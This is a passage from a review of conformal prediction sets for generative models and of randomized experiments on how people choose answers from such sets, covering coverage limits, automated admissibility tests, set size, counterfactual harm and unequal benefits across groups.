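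A separate predictor estimates f, the chance that a single sample will be admissible, from the question alone. If the samples are independent, the number needed to succeed with probability 1 − α is

⌈ln α / ln(1 − f)⌉.

The predictor may be wrong, so the method measures how far the actual numbers exceeded its estimates on the calibration questions and adds a correction to every new estimate. The next table uses α = 0.1, the study's limit of 25 samples, and an invented correction of two samples.

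| Estimated chance per sample | Estimated samples | With correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 6 | the system draws 6 answers |
| 10% | 22 | 24 | the system draws 24 answers |
| 5% | 45 | 47 | the system abstains |

The set contains every distinct answer among the samples, with no filter for quality. Shahrokhi and colleagues compared the method with conformal language modeling on mathematics, programming and trivia questions, using GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024. A program was admissible if it ran correctly on test cases.

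The two methods differed most at low tolerated error rates. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, conformal language modeling found no valid thresholds until the tolerated error rate reached 20%, and found them in every trial only once the rate reached 25%. Without valid thresholds, it returns no sets for any question. Generative Prediction Sets can abstain on the hardest questions and answer the others, so it produced some sets even at an error rate of about 10%. At error rates of 30% and above, its sets were about as large as the best ones from conformal language modeling. Generative Prediction Sets did less well on one programming benchmark, where the predictor had only 150 training examples.

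The formal guarantee counts an abstention as a success, because abstaining is treated as returning every possible text, one of which must be right. 90% coverage here therefore doesn't mean that 90% of sets contain a usable answer. Shahrokhi and colleagues also report the share of all questions that received an actual set with an admissible answer in it. At an error rate of about 10%, the better version of their method achieved at least 45% on this measure for three of the benchmarks. At 45%, the system would be abstaining on roughly 45% of questions while meeting a 90% target. Abstentions can still help a reviewer, who learns which questions to answer without the model.

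### Signals from inside the model

All these methods depend on a score that puts admissible answers ahead of the others. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, look for a better score inside the language model. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction of the next word from each one. For a question x and an answer y, the new score adds up how much the question reduces the model's surprise at the answer in every layer ℓ:

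LI(x → y) = Σ [H_ℓ(y without x) − H_ℓ(y given x)],

where H_ℓ is the average negative log probability of the answer's words at that layer. A high total means that the answer depends strongly on the question. The method rescales the totals within each question, gives them equal weight with how often the model produced the answer, and then applies ordinary split conformal prediction.

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses from Qwen-2.5-7B to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and grouped those with the same meaning. At a tolerated miss rate of 30%, the sets averaged 1.98 answers and missed on 19.2% of questions. The better of two earlier scores gave sets that averaged 2.30 answers and missed on 21.5%. On CoQA, whose questions are about a passage of text, the new sets were smaller (2.09 answers against 2.42) but missed about as often.

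The score also helped when the calibration questions came from one academic subject and the test questions from another. Averaged over five models, the miss rate fell from 14.4% to 11.9% and set size from 2.17 to 1.80. But those questions were multiple choice, and no coverage guarantee applies when the calibration and test questions come from different subjects.

These gains amount to about a third of an answer per question, which would save a reviewer little reading. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies don't usually give customers of their commercial models. Wang and colleagues used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, their sets of about two short answers are far more practical than seven X-ray reports.

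### The floor on the error rate

Coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which the model samples an admissible answer. If no sample is admissible for 12% of questions, for example, a target of 90% is out of reach. Wang and colleagues call the resulting floor on the error rate the minimum manageable risk level. With N calibration questions, they calculate it as

lowest usable α = (number of questions with no admissible sample) / (N + 1).

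For 60 such questions out of 500, this is 60/501, or just under 12%.

GPT-4o mini gave a correct answer within 25 samples on about 85% of the MATH problems, so a method that never abstains must miss the correct answer on at least about 15%. Conformal language modeling needed a tolerated error rate of at least 20% because its filters sometimes discard correct answers. Generative Prediction Sets can meet a 90% target on the same problems only by abstaining. If 15 out of 100 problems have no correct sample, it must abstain on at least five of them to keep misses down to ten. It can't identify those problems perfectly, so it also abstains on some that it could have answered.

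Wang and colleagues keep the impossible questions in the calibration data, because removing them would change which questions the guarantee applies to. If a team drops the impossible 12% and calibrates to 90% on the rest, coverage over all questions may be only 0.9 × 0.88 ≈ 79%.

Drawing more samples lowers the floor on the error rate when admissible answers are rare but possible. If each sample has a 10% chance of being admissible, 20 independent samples include an admissible answer 88% of the time, and 40 samples do so 99% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the figures are only 18% and 33%. Using a stronger model lowers the floor more effectively. In the tests by Shahrokhi and colleagues, models that solved more problems also generally produced smaller sets at the same target.

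### Getting different answers from the same model

Extra samples are also less useful when the model repeats the same answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 36 prompts such as "Write a short article about a well-known physicist", for which hundreds of people would be valid choices. Ten independent samples named only 2.9 different valid people on average. All 100 of Llama 4's articles on a physicist were about Stephen Hawking. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, changed the wording but rarely the person.

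The models could produce many more names than this. When a user asked for a different person in each of nine follow-up messages, the average rose to 8.2 valid names. Starting a new conversation each time with a list of names to avoid gave 7.8. Asking for ten responses at once also helped every model, but less than the follow-up requests did. Kirsten and colleagues tested these alternatives only on the naming task. On a second task, mathematical proofs, they used only independent samples and found that models often repeated one standard proof.

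Repeatedly asking a model for new answers can also produce invalid ones. When Kirsten and colleagues continued the lists of excluded names for 100 rounds, 71% of the names from one small model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid. A reviewer who receives more varied answers may therefore have more errors to reject.

Variety doesn't guarantee better coverage either. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of the Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. It compared three ways of getting several solutions: sampling them independently, asking for them all in one request, and asking repeatedly while showing the model its earlier solutions. In every version, the second and third methods produced more varied wording and calculations than independent sampling. But independent samples were the most likely to include at least one correct final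 answer.

| Model | Independent samples | One list | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 94% | 79% | 92% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the lists, which averaged two to four usable solutions, while independent sampling averaged four to five. Troshin and colleagues also attribute part of the loss to solutions their software couldn't read. But sequential requests usually gave about as many solutions as independent sampling and still did slightly worse. These problems have one right answer, which the models usually found at the first attempt, so different routes to it added little coverage. Variety should matter more when a model's most likely answer is wrong, or when a question has several good answers and the reviewer needs a particular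 one.

A team could combine these ways of asking with conformal calibration. The method requires exchangeable questions, but the answers to a single question can depend on one another, as long as the system generates them the same way during calibration and use. The team would have to measure coverage for each way of asking, since more varied sets may not contain more right answers.

### Who decides what is admissible

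Every coverage figure in this section comes from an automatic test. Quach and colleagues write that the most reliable alternative is to have real users judge the answers, or take the majority vote of people with clear guidelines, but that this is often costly. With 600 calibration X-rays and 20 drafts for each, radiologists would have to judge 12,000 reports. SCOPE-Gen would reduce that to about 2,500, which would still take a lot of expert time, and a team would need new labels if its questions changed. Kladny and colleagues designed SCOPE-Gen for experts who check answers by hand, but left experiments with such experts to future work.

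The automated tests accept some bad answers and reject some good ones. In the X-ray example with the scarring, the third draft passed even though it named the wrong lung. The 14 medical labels don't distinguish left from right, so the software treated the draft as matching the radiologist's report. A radiologist would probably have rejected it, but because it was the only one of the three drafts that passed, the benchmark counted the set as a success.

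A news example shows the opposite mistake, in which the test rejects a summary that a person might accept. The article was about part of a boat that had drifted to Oregon, probably after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. The system generated 19 summaries and kept eight. The first said that a section of boat believed to be from the tsunami had been found off Oregon and that biologists considered the environmental threat small. The last said almost exactly the same, but only the last passed, because small differences in wording raised its overlap with the reference summary above the cutoff. A human reviewer might have accepted the first summary without needing the other seven.

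Wrongly passing a bad answer is more serious than wrongly rejecting a good one, because it makes the stated coverage too high. Suppose that 90% of sets contain an answer that passes the automatic test, but in one in ten of those sets a reviewer would reject every answer that passed. Coverage by the reviewer's standard is then 81%. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds for the true standard if the automatic test is conservative, meaning that it never passes an answer that the true standard would reject. A conservative test produces larger sets, however, because the system keeps sampling after it has found a good answer.

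The size of this gap probably depends on the task. A program that passes thorough test cases is likely to be acceptable in most respects, although tests can miss errors and don't show whether the code is easy to maintain. Exact matching works well for trivia answers with one standard form. Using another language model as the judge can work for simple checks. Kirsten and colleagues labelled 100 outputs by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs every time. But the judge only had to identify the person or type of proof in each output, and the researchers warn that such judges are unreliable on quality in expert fields. Deciding whether a medical report is safe to sign is much closer to judging expert quality than to these simple checks. Another option is to calibrate on the candidates that people actually choose.

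### From coverage to a reviewer's accuracy

Coverage is the accuracy of a reviewer who must choose from the set and always picks an admissible answer when there is one. Real reviewers may do much worse. For example, suppose sets of seven X-ray reports have 70% coverage, close to the SCOPE-Gen result, and no set contains more than one admissible report. A radiologist who always recognized the admissible report would choose it 70% of the time, while someone picking at random would choose it 10% of the time. The benchmarks measure the coverage and size of the sets, but they don't measure how often a real radiologist would choose an admissible report, or whether the same radiologist would do better with a single draft.

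## Randomized experiments in which people could ignore the set

In the experiments below, researchers randomly assigned participants to see different kinds of model output and measured how well they chose. All participants could choose an answer outside the set. Every task used a fixed list of labels, so participants who doubted the set could look for another label on the full list.

### An early test with 30 people

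Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, asked 30 people to label 18 small photographs. Half saw the model's top label for each image, and half saw a conformal set with a target coverage of 90%. Both groups got 76% of the images right, but the people who saw sets reported more trust in the model (8.0 out of 10, against 5.9) and rated its predictions more useful (6.9 against 5.4).

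The equal accuracy is weak evidence that sets make no difference. With 15 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation between participants or larger. The differences between displays in the next experiment were smaller, at 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations.

The choice of images is another problem. Babbar and colleagues chose images for which the set always contained the right label, so coverage was 100%, while the top label was wrong for six of them. Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picked images aren't exchangeable with the calibration data, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply. The selection probably favoured the sets, because someone who always recognized the right label in a set would have scored 100%, while someone who accepted every top label would have scored 67%.

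A second experiment, with 60 people and 15 other images, compared ordinary conformal sets with a system that showed smaller sets and sometimes none. Accuracy was 76% with this system and 67% with the ordinary sets. For three of the images, the ordinary set contained only wrong labels. The set for an image of a forest, for example, was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. The other system left these three images to the participant and indicated that it was unsure.

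People who saw the misleading sets chose one of the wrong labels in them 93% of the time, so they were right at most 7% of the time. Judging from the averages, people who saw no set were right on roughly a quarter of these images. Three hard images are a small sample, but the result suggests that people don't reliably ignore a bad set even when they are allowed to.

### Conformal sets against top-3 sets

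Cresswell and colleagues ran a much larger test on the three tasks described earlier: labeling objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in Reddit comments and types of named entity. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 450 people. Each person did one task with no help, with top-3 sets or with conformal sets, and each of the nine combinations had 50 people. The researchers set the target coverage for the conformal sets to match the top-3 sets' coverage on the calibration data, so the two kinds of set contained the right label about equally often.

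All participants saw every possible label. The groups with help also saw the set and its coverage. No one saw the model's ranking or probabilities. Participants practised on 20 examples, earned a bonus for right answers and learned the correct label after each response. The photographs of objects appeared for only 0.22 seconds to make the task harder.

The next table gives the differences in accuracy as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores.

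| Task | Top-3 sets over no help | Conformal sets over no help | Conformal sets over top-3 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Named entities | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Every difference except the 0.3 was statistically significant. On the Reddit comments, where the effect was 0.4, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 sets.

People must have made this gain by choosing better from the sets they saw, because coverage was slightly lower for the conformal sets. If they never chose the right emotion when it wasn't in the set, they picked correctly in 64% of covered cases with conformal sets and 59% with top-3 sets. Both figures are upper limits, since any correct answer from outside the set would lower them.

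The experiment doesn't show why people chose better. Conformal sets were smaller on average, so people had fewer wrong labels to reject, but the size of each set also indicated how sure the model was. Separating these explanations would require another group whose sets had the same average size but varied in size at random. No group saw only the model's top answer, so the experiment also can't show whether a set is better than a single answer.

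The effect on speed was mixed. People with conformal sets answered fastest on average on two tasks, but the difference from the other groups was statistically significant only on named entities. On the Reddit comments, people with no help were the fastest. Reading a set takes time, which can cancel out the time a shortlist saves.

### Singletons, set size and the strength of the model

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. These questions were easier, which explains part of the high accuracy on them, since people with no help were also more accurate on these than on other questions. But people who saw the single-label sets were more accurate still, and their advantage over the other groups was larger than on questions with bigger sets.

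On an easy question, the top-3 group had to reject two wrong labels, while the conformal group saw only the model's top answer. Much of the advantage of conformal sets therefore came from not showing alternatives when the model was confident, which complicates the case for alternatives. High accuracy on single-answer sets also doesn't show that people noticed when the answer was wrong.

Cresswell and colleagues tested larger sets on another 150 people. For the Reddit comments, they kept the model and the target coverage but used a less efficient version of the conformal method, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. At any given set size, people did about as well as before, but the less efficient version produced fewer single-label sets.

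They also repeated the object task with a weaker model, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. Its sets also had lower coverage, around 80%. Moving from the weaker model to the stronger one raised accuracy much more for people with conformal sets than for people with top-3 sets, although coverage rose by a similar amount in both groups. More of the stronger model's conformal sets had only one label, whereas a top-3 set always has three. As models improve, more conformal sets are therefore single answers, and alternatives are kept for the harder cases.

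### Did people know when to reject a set?

People with conformal sets answered from them about as often as the sets' stated coverage would suggest.

| Task | Stated coverage | Answers from top-3 sets | Answers from conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Named entities | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of a set may help people judge when to trust it. These averages are weak evidence for that, because someone who rejected 8% of the emotion sets at random would have the same rejection rate as someone who rejected exactly the 8% that missed the answer. Participants may also have matched their rate to the number on the screen. For one comment, the screen read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by three emotions. That wording applies the average coverage to a single case,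 the misreading discussed earlier.

### When the model alone did better

On the object task, even people with no help were more accurate than the model's top answer. On the other two tasks, the model alone was more accurate than every group of people, including those with conformal sets. It named 67.2% of the emotions correctly, while people with conformal sets named 59.1%.

Part of this gap may come from the design. The screens hid the model's ranking, so participants could tell which answer it ranked first only when the set contained a single answer. Also, unlike the object model, the models that beat people were trained on other examples from the same datasets, and so learned from the labellers' habits.

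Those habits matter when the right answer is debatable. One comment read "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", and the set contained admiration, approval and optimism. The dataset's answer was optimism, so a participant who chose approval was marked wrong. Hullman and colleagues similarly criticize accuracy as a measure of decision quality, because a judgment can be reasonable on the available evidence and still turn out wrong. In their example, a doctor correctly identifies melanoma as the most likely diagnosis from an image, but the patient has psoriasis. This problem makes the comparison with the model harder to interpret, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between the three groups, who were all held to the same standard.

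The results also varied by label, which the averages don't show. People with conformal sets tended to do worse than people with no help on objects such as bandages, batteries and buckets, which the model often got wrong. People with conformal sets sometimes did better than both the model and people alone on other objects, including backpacks, books and candles.

### Choosing among a thousand labels

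Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included the comparison that Cresswell and colleagues left out. They assigned 600 people to four displays: no help, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The top-1 and top-10 displays also gave the model's probability for each label. The sets listed labels in order of confidence but gave no probabilities.

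Participants chose from 1,000 possible labels, which they could search by keyword or browse in a tree of categories. Each person labelled 16 images, of which four were clear and twelve were heavily blurred or covered in artificial snow or frost. The distorted images tested what happens when new cases don't resemble the calibration data.

| Display | All images | Clear images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
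| No help | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| Top label | 63% | 74% | 59% |
| Top ten labels | 64% | 76% | 59% |
| Conformal set | 66% | 73% | 63% |

All three displays helped a great deal, and the differences between them were small. Conformal sets did best overall only because of the distorted images, which made up three quarters of the test. If these averages held, people shown a single top label would do slightly better than people shown a set when fewer than a fifth of the images were distorted, though a difference that small could be chance. On the distorted images, people with sets did better than both people alone and the model alone, whose top label was right 52% of the time.

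#### Easy and hard images

The researchers classed images as easy or hard by how much probability the model gave the right label. The model's top label was right for all the easy images and few of the hard ones, so a single answer was almost bound to do well on easy images and badly on hard ones. In practice, a reviewer doesn't know in advance whether a case is easy or hard.

On the easy distorted images, every display contained the right label, so the top label was always correct and alternatives could not help. People were right 89.6% of the time with the top label alone, 85.7% with ten labels and 79.5% with a set. The drop of about ten percentage points with sets is the loss described in the theory section, where a reviewer rejects a correct first answer in favor of a wrong alternative.

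The sets for the hard distorted images were very large, averaging 30.1 labels for the half of the images with smaller sets and 90.8 for the other half.

| Display | Smaller sets: right label shown | Smaller sets: people right | Larger sets: right label shown | Larger sets: people right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten labels | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
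| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown the top-1 or top-10 display. But on images where the sets averaged about 91 labels, they were no more accurate than people with no help, even though nine in ten sets contained the right answer. On these images, the top-1 and top-10 displays made people less accurate than having no help, probably because people relied on wrong suggestions.

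Much of the conformal sets' advantage over the top ten labels came from including the right label more often. On the images with smaller sets, when the right label was included, people could have picked it at most about half the time with conformal sets and at most 60% of the time with ten labels. Picking from ten labels may well have been easier than picking from 30.

The sets also had unusually good coverage on the distorted images in the test. Coverage was 95% across the images that participants saw, but between 72% and 91% for the five types of distortion in the full pool. A real system's sets could therefore help less with unfamiliar images than these did. Each column of accuracies in the table is based on only ten photographs, which may be why people with no help were so much better on the images with larger sets. Zhang and colleagues could not explain that result.

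Set size also mattered on clear images. When sets for hard clear images averaged 8.0 labels, people were right 74.2% of the time with sets, 64.5% with ten labels and 55.6% with one label, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When the sets averaged 51.5 labels, accuracy with them was only 52.8%.

#### How people used the displays

People often overlooked a right answer they were shown. When participants with sets mislabelled a clear image, the set contained the right label about 60% of the time. Among participants shown ten labels, the right label was on the list in 80% of such errors.

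People shown a single label seem to have been more likely to look elsewhere when it was wrong. In the top-1 group, 60% said they used the category tree to find a better label, compared with 23% and 28% in the groups with longer lists. On distorted images, almost half of the people shown prediction sets chose all their answers from the labels displayed, compared with a quarter of those shown ten labels and 3% of those shown one.

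Wrong suggestions could also be useful clues. On the hard clear images with smaller sets, people who saw only the top label were about as accurate as people with no help. But their answers were closer to the right one in the tree of categories, an average of 1.8 steps away compared with 2.4 for people with no help. A reviewer of generated text might also use a flawed draft to work out a better answer, though none of these experiments tested that.

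Participants did not value sets more than the other displays, although Babbar and colleagues found greater trust in sets. When asked what they would pay to keep their display for another 16 images, participants offered an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.70 for one label. Sets had raised the expected bonus by only about $0.98, so the participants who saw them overestimated the benefit, as the other groups did with their displays.

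### Why the two larger studies differ

Cresswell and colleagues found a consistent advantage for conformal sets, while Zhang and colleagues found an advantage only under some conditions. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
| Average set size | 1.7 to 2.5, depending on the task | 2.6 to 90.8, depending on the type of image |
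| Alternatives to conformal sets | no help, top 3 | no help, top 1, top 10 |
| Probabilities shown | never | with top 1 and top 10 only |
| Coverage | similar for both kinds of set | often much higher for conformal sets |
| Choice of cases | random draws from the test data | equal numbers of easy and hard, with smaller and larger sets |
| Answers per person | 50 or 100 | 16 |

The number of labels probably matters most, because having more labels allows larger sets. A set can contain 90 kinds of object but at most 10 emotions. The choice of images made the sets even larger. More than half of the clear images in the pool that Zhang and colleagues drew from had sets of at most one label, yet the clear images in the test had sets averaging about 20. Sets with exactly one label, where conformal sets had helped most in the other study, were therefore much rarer than they would be in ordinary use.

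The top-1 and top-10 displays may also have had an advantage because they showed probabilities. Of the 35 people shown ten labels who said they trusted the model, about half reported relying more on labels with a high probability. People shown sets saw the labels in order but without probabilities. A system could show a conformal set with a probability beside each label, but no group in these experiments saw that combination.

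In both studies, people did worse with larger sets, but this doesn't prove that size was the cause. The method gives larger sets to cases that are hard for the model, and these tend to be hard for people too. A better test would keep the cases the same and change only the sets. The second experiment by Babbar and colleagues comes closest to this. On the 12 images where both systems' sets contained the right label, people were right 88% of the time with the smaller sets and 81% with the larger ones (p = 0.058). However, the system with smaller sets sometimes indicated that it was unsure, which may have changed how people treated its other suggestions.

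These set sizes don't apply directly to generated text. If large sets do harm because comparing candidates takes effort, the harm should appear with far fewer drafts than labels, since drafts take more effort to compare.

### Unequal benefits across groups

A display that helps on average can help much more with some groups of cases than with others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 new participants and three new tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph, naming an occupation from a short biography, and identifying the emotion in a voice recording. They grouped the cases by the age of the person in the photograph and by the gender of the person in the biography or recording.

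Calibrating each group separately can give all groups the same coverage, but it has to use larger sets for a group that is harder to classify, while the easier group's sets shrink. For the photographs, separate calibration cut the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points but increased the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels.

If people choose better from small sets, equal coverage could make the benefits less equal across groups. The researchers compared participants without help to participants who saw sets of each kind, all with a target coverage of 90%. The next table gives odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty. A value above 1 means sets improved that group's odds of a right answer.

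| Task and group | One threshold for everyone | Separate threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: middle-aged | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings: women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings: men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

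For someone who is right 70% of the time alone, an odds ratio of 1.37 would raise accuracy to about 76%, and one of 0.91 would lower it to 68%. Separate thresholds made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. For the recordings, a single threshold helped almost equally with men's and women's voices, but separate thresholds helped considerably more with women's.

The direction of the effect was consistent, but the evidence for individual groups is weaker. The test data contained few photographs of older people, and the apparent harm to that group was not statistically significant. The researchers also report the ratio between the most and least helped groups, but they did not formally test whether it differs between methods.

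Cresswell and colleagues recommend making average set sizes or the frequency of singletons similar across groups, because differences in these measures matched differences in benefit more closely than differences in coverage did. But similar set sizes did not always make the benefit similar. The experiment's third kind of set used a threshold chosen to control average size. For the biographies, the average sizes of these sets for women and men differed by only 0.01 labels, but the odds ratios were 1.91 for women and 1.42 for men, slightly more unequal than with separate thresholds.

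*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five ways of building sets and a fourth task, predicting income brackets, with language models answering in place of people. Benefits were more unequal for methods with larger gaps in set size, on every task, and also for methods with smaller gaps in coverage. One method often kept the benefits fairly equal while still improving accuracy. It groups labels of similar difficulty and gives each group its own threshold, ignoring the age, gender or race of the person concerned.

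Language models are an uncertain substitute for human participants here. Liu and colleagues tested them on the three tasks from the human experiment, and in each task separate thresholds gave less equal results than a single threshold, as they had with people. All three orderings would match one time in eight even if the models' results were unrelated to people's. The sizes of the effects differed widely. With separate thresholds on the recordings, the odds improved 28% more for one gender than for the other among people, and 79% more among language models. On the biographies, the differences were 33% among people and 8% among language models.

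## Experiments and reanalyses in which people had to choose from the set

People benefit from being free to ignore a set only if they can tell when it is wrong. In the experiment by Babbar and colleagues, people shown only wrong labels usually chose one of them anyway. If people must choose from the set, they don't need to make that judgment, and the designer can tune the coverage to maximize their accuracy.

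The original tests of the first such system used only simulated experts, whose choices followed a formula for how people choose. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested the effect of requiring people to choose from the set on 2,751 participants. They compare the restriction to automated aircraft controls that stop pilots from taking certain actions.

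### Restricted choice against free choice

Participants labelled 1,200 photographs distorted with visual noise, using 16 possible labels such as bear, bicycle and oven. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier's top label was right 84.8% of the time. For each photograph, the researchers worked out every set that a conformal system with their 120 calibration images could produce. This gave 19,200 combinations of photograph and set. Participants gave 194,407 answers, about ten per combination.

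In the restricted version, the question listed only the labels in the set. The free version added an option called "Other", which let people choose a label from outside the set. When a set was empty, people in both versions could choose any label.

People were more accurate with restricted choice at every error rate where the system was competitive. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot these accuracies without stating the highest one, but a later reanalysis of the same answers implies that it was at least about 85%. The reanalysis used sets that always include the model's top label. The smallest of these sets contain only that label, so people who must choose from them are exactly as accurate as the model, and the best setting must do at least as well. In a simulation with the same type of image, described below, the best setting reached 92%.

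To explain why people did better when they had to choose from the set, the researchers analyzed the version in which people could choose any label. They counted how often people found the right label when the set omitted it, and how often they chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one. The second was more common at every competitive error rate.

This count doesn't fully explain the result, because some of those wrong answers came from inside the set, and restriction would not have prevented them. The result also depends on how many right answers people lose by leaving the set. Suppose coverage is 95%, so the set omits the right label in five of every 100 cases, and people with free choice get two of those five right. Free choice is then worse if people lose more than two right answers in the other 95 cases because of it. Since restriction gave higher accuracy overall, the losses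 must have been larger than the gains.

The result comes from one task that used everyday objects and no specialists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with experts such as doctors, but note that these would be expensive, since their own study cost £7,150 without experts.

### Do smaller sets make people more accurate?

In the free-choice experiments, harder cases tended to have larger sets, so it was unclear whether size itself did any harm. Here each photograph appeared with many different sets, and the researchers grouped the photographs by how often people labelled them correctly. Among sets that contained the right label, people did better with smaller ones, except on easy photographs, where almost everyone was right whatever the size.

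This is good evidence that set size matters, but the small sets came more often from photographs that were easy for the model to classify, because a set of two contains the right label only if the model ranked that label first or second. Grouping the photographs by how hard they were for people reduces this imbalance but may not remove it.

The researchers call the pattern interventional monotonicity. If a small set and a larger set that includes it both contain the right label, then

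P(right answer from the small set) ≥ P(right answer from the larger set).

An experiment can test this by showing the two sets to different people. Counterfactual monotonicity is the stronger assumption that each person who picks the right label from the larger set would also have picked it from the smaller one, with everything else the same. Suppose 70 of 100 people succeed with the larger set and 80 of another 100 succeed with the smaller one. These averages fit both assumptions, but some of the 70 might still have failed with the smaller set. No experiment can test counterfactual monotonicity directly, because someone who has already seen a photograph with one set can't see it for the first time with the other.

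Under the stronger assumption, one answer provides information about many thresholds. Suppose a photograph shows a bear, and the model ranks the labels dog, bear, cat and elephant in that order. A person sees the set {dog, bear, cat}. The table shows what would have happened with other sets, depending on the person's choice.

| Other possible set | Person chose "bear" | Person chose "cat" |
|---|---|---|
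| {dog} | wrong | wrong |
| {dog, bear} | right | unknown |
| {dog, bear, cat, elephant} | unknown | wrong |

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez use this to search for the best threshold while people work. In each round, their algorithm tries the middle threshold among those it has not yet learned about, and each answer gives information about at least half of them. With 120 thresholds, about seven answers give some information about every threshold, whereas testing each one separately would take 120. The algorithm then drops thresholds that are clearly worse than another and starts a new round.

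In the experiment's data, people were more accurate at the thresholds this search found than at the threshold chosen with the older formula for simulated experts. The search also worked when the assumption was violated. When the researchers scrambled the outcomes for every photograph, a variant still found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best. However, the search needs the right answer after each case, and many organizations find that out late or never.

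### When the system causes a mistake

A system can raise average accuracy and still make people fail on cases they would have got right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and shows how to limit it.

Suppose a person working alone would label 77 of 100 photographs correctly. The sets omit the right label for five photographs, including three that the person would have got right. Those three are cases of harm, even if the sets also correct 15 of the person's other mistakes. Under counterfactual monotonicity there are no others, because someone who finds the right label on the full list would also find it in any smaller set that contains it. The rate of harm is then

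P(the person is right alone and the set omits the right label).

Designers can estimate this from the answers people give without help, before anyone uses the system.

The testable assumption, interventional monotonicity, gives only a range for harm. The lower end is the same probability, 3% in the example. The upper end adds the cases where the person is wrong alone and the set contains the right label. In the example, the person is wrong alone on 23 photographs, and the sets cover 21 of these. Interventional monotonicity implies that people using the sets fail on at most 21 covered photographs, but these need not be the same 21. In the worst case, they would have got all 21 right alone, and harm is 24%.

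A range of 3% to 24% is too wide to be reassuring, and the actual ranges were often wide too. With one classifier, the upper end was about 23% at every threshold. A designer who wants a useful limit on harm therefore has to rely on the assumption that no experiment can test.

To set the limit, Straitouri and colleagues use conformal risk control, which extends the conformal method from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Under counterfactual monotonicity, it chooses the smallest sets for which

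(harmful cases in the calibration data + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration examples and α is now the highest acceptable rate of harm. With 120 examples and a limit of 5%, the sets may harm at most five calibration cases. With a limit of 1%, they may harm none. As with coverage, the guarantee is an average over new cases and calibration sets.

The researchers tested the method on two existing collections of human answers. In one, 145 people had labelled photographs without help, and the researchers used a formula to estimate how they would have chosen from sets. The other came from the experiment with 2,751 people. Every system that removed any labels caused some harm. On the photographs used in that experiment, the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so keeping to the limit reduced accuracy somewhat. With less distorted photographs, there was almost no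 conflict between accuracy and limiting harm.

The measure counts all mistakes equally. A hospital might reasonably give up some average accuracy to avoid turning correct cancer diagnoses into wrong ones, but it would need a version of the measure that weighs errors by their consequences. Straitouri and colleagues leave that version to future work.

### Leaving out the most likely answer

Tuning the threshold finds the best conformal sets, but other kinds of sets may be better. Conformal sets include labels in the order of the model's ranking, so they can't leave out one label and include another ranked below it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best set leaves out the top-ranked label.

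Suppose the probabilities of three labels are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. When the correct label is A, a person guesses at random. When it is B or C, the person is right 60% of the time and otherwise chooses A.

| Set | Coverage | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 40% | 40% |
| {A, B} | 75% | 41% |
| {A, B, C} | 100% | 49% |
| {B, C} | 60% | 60% |

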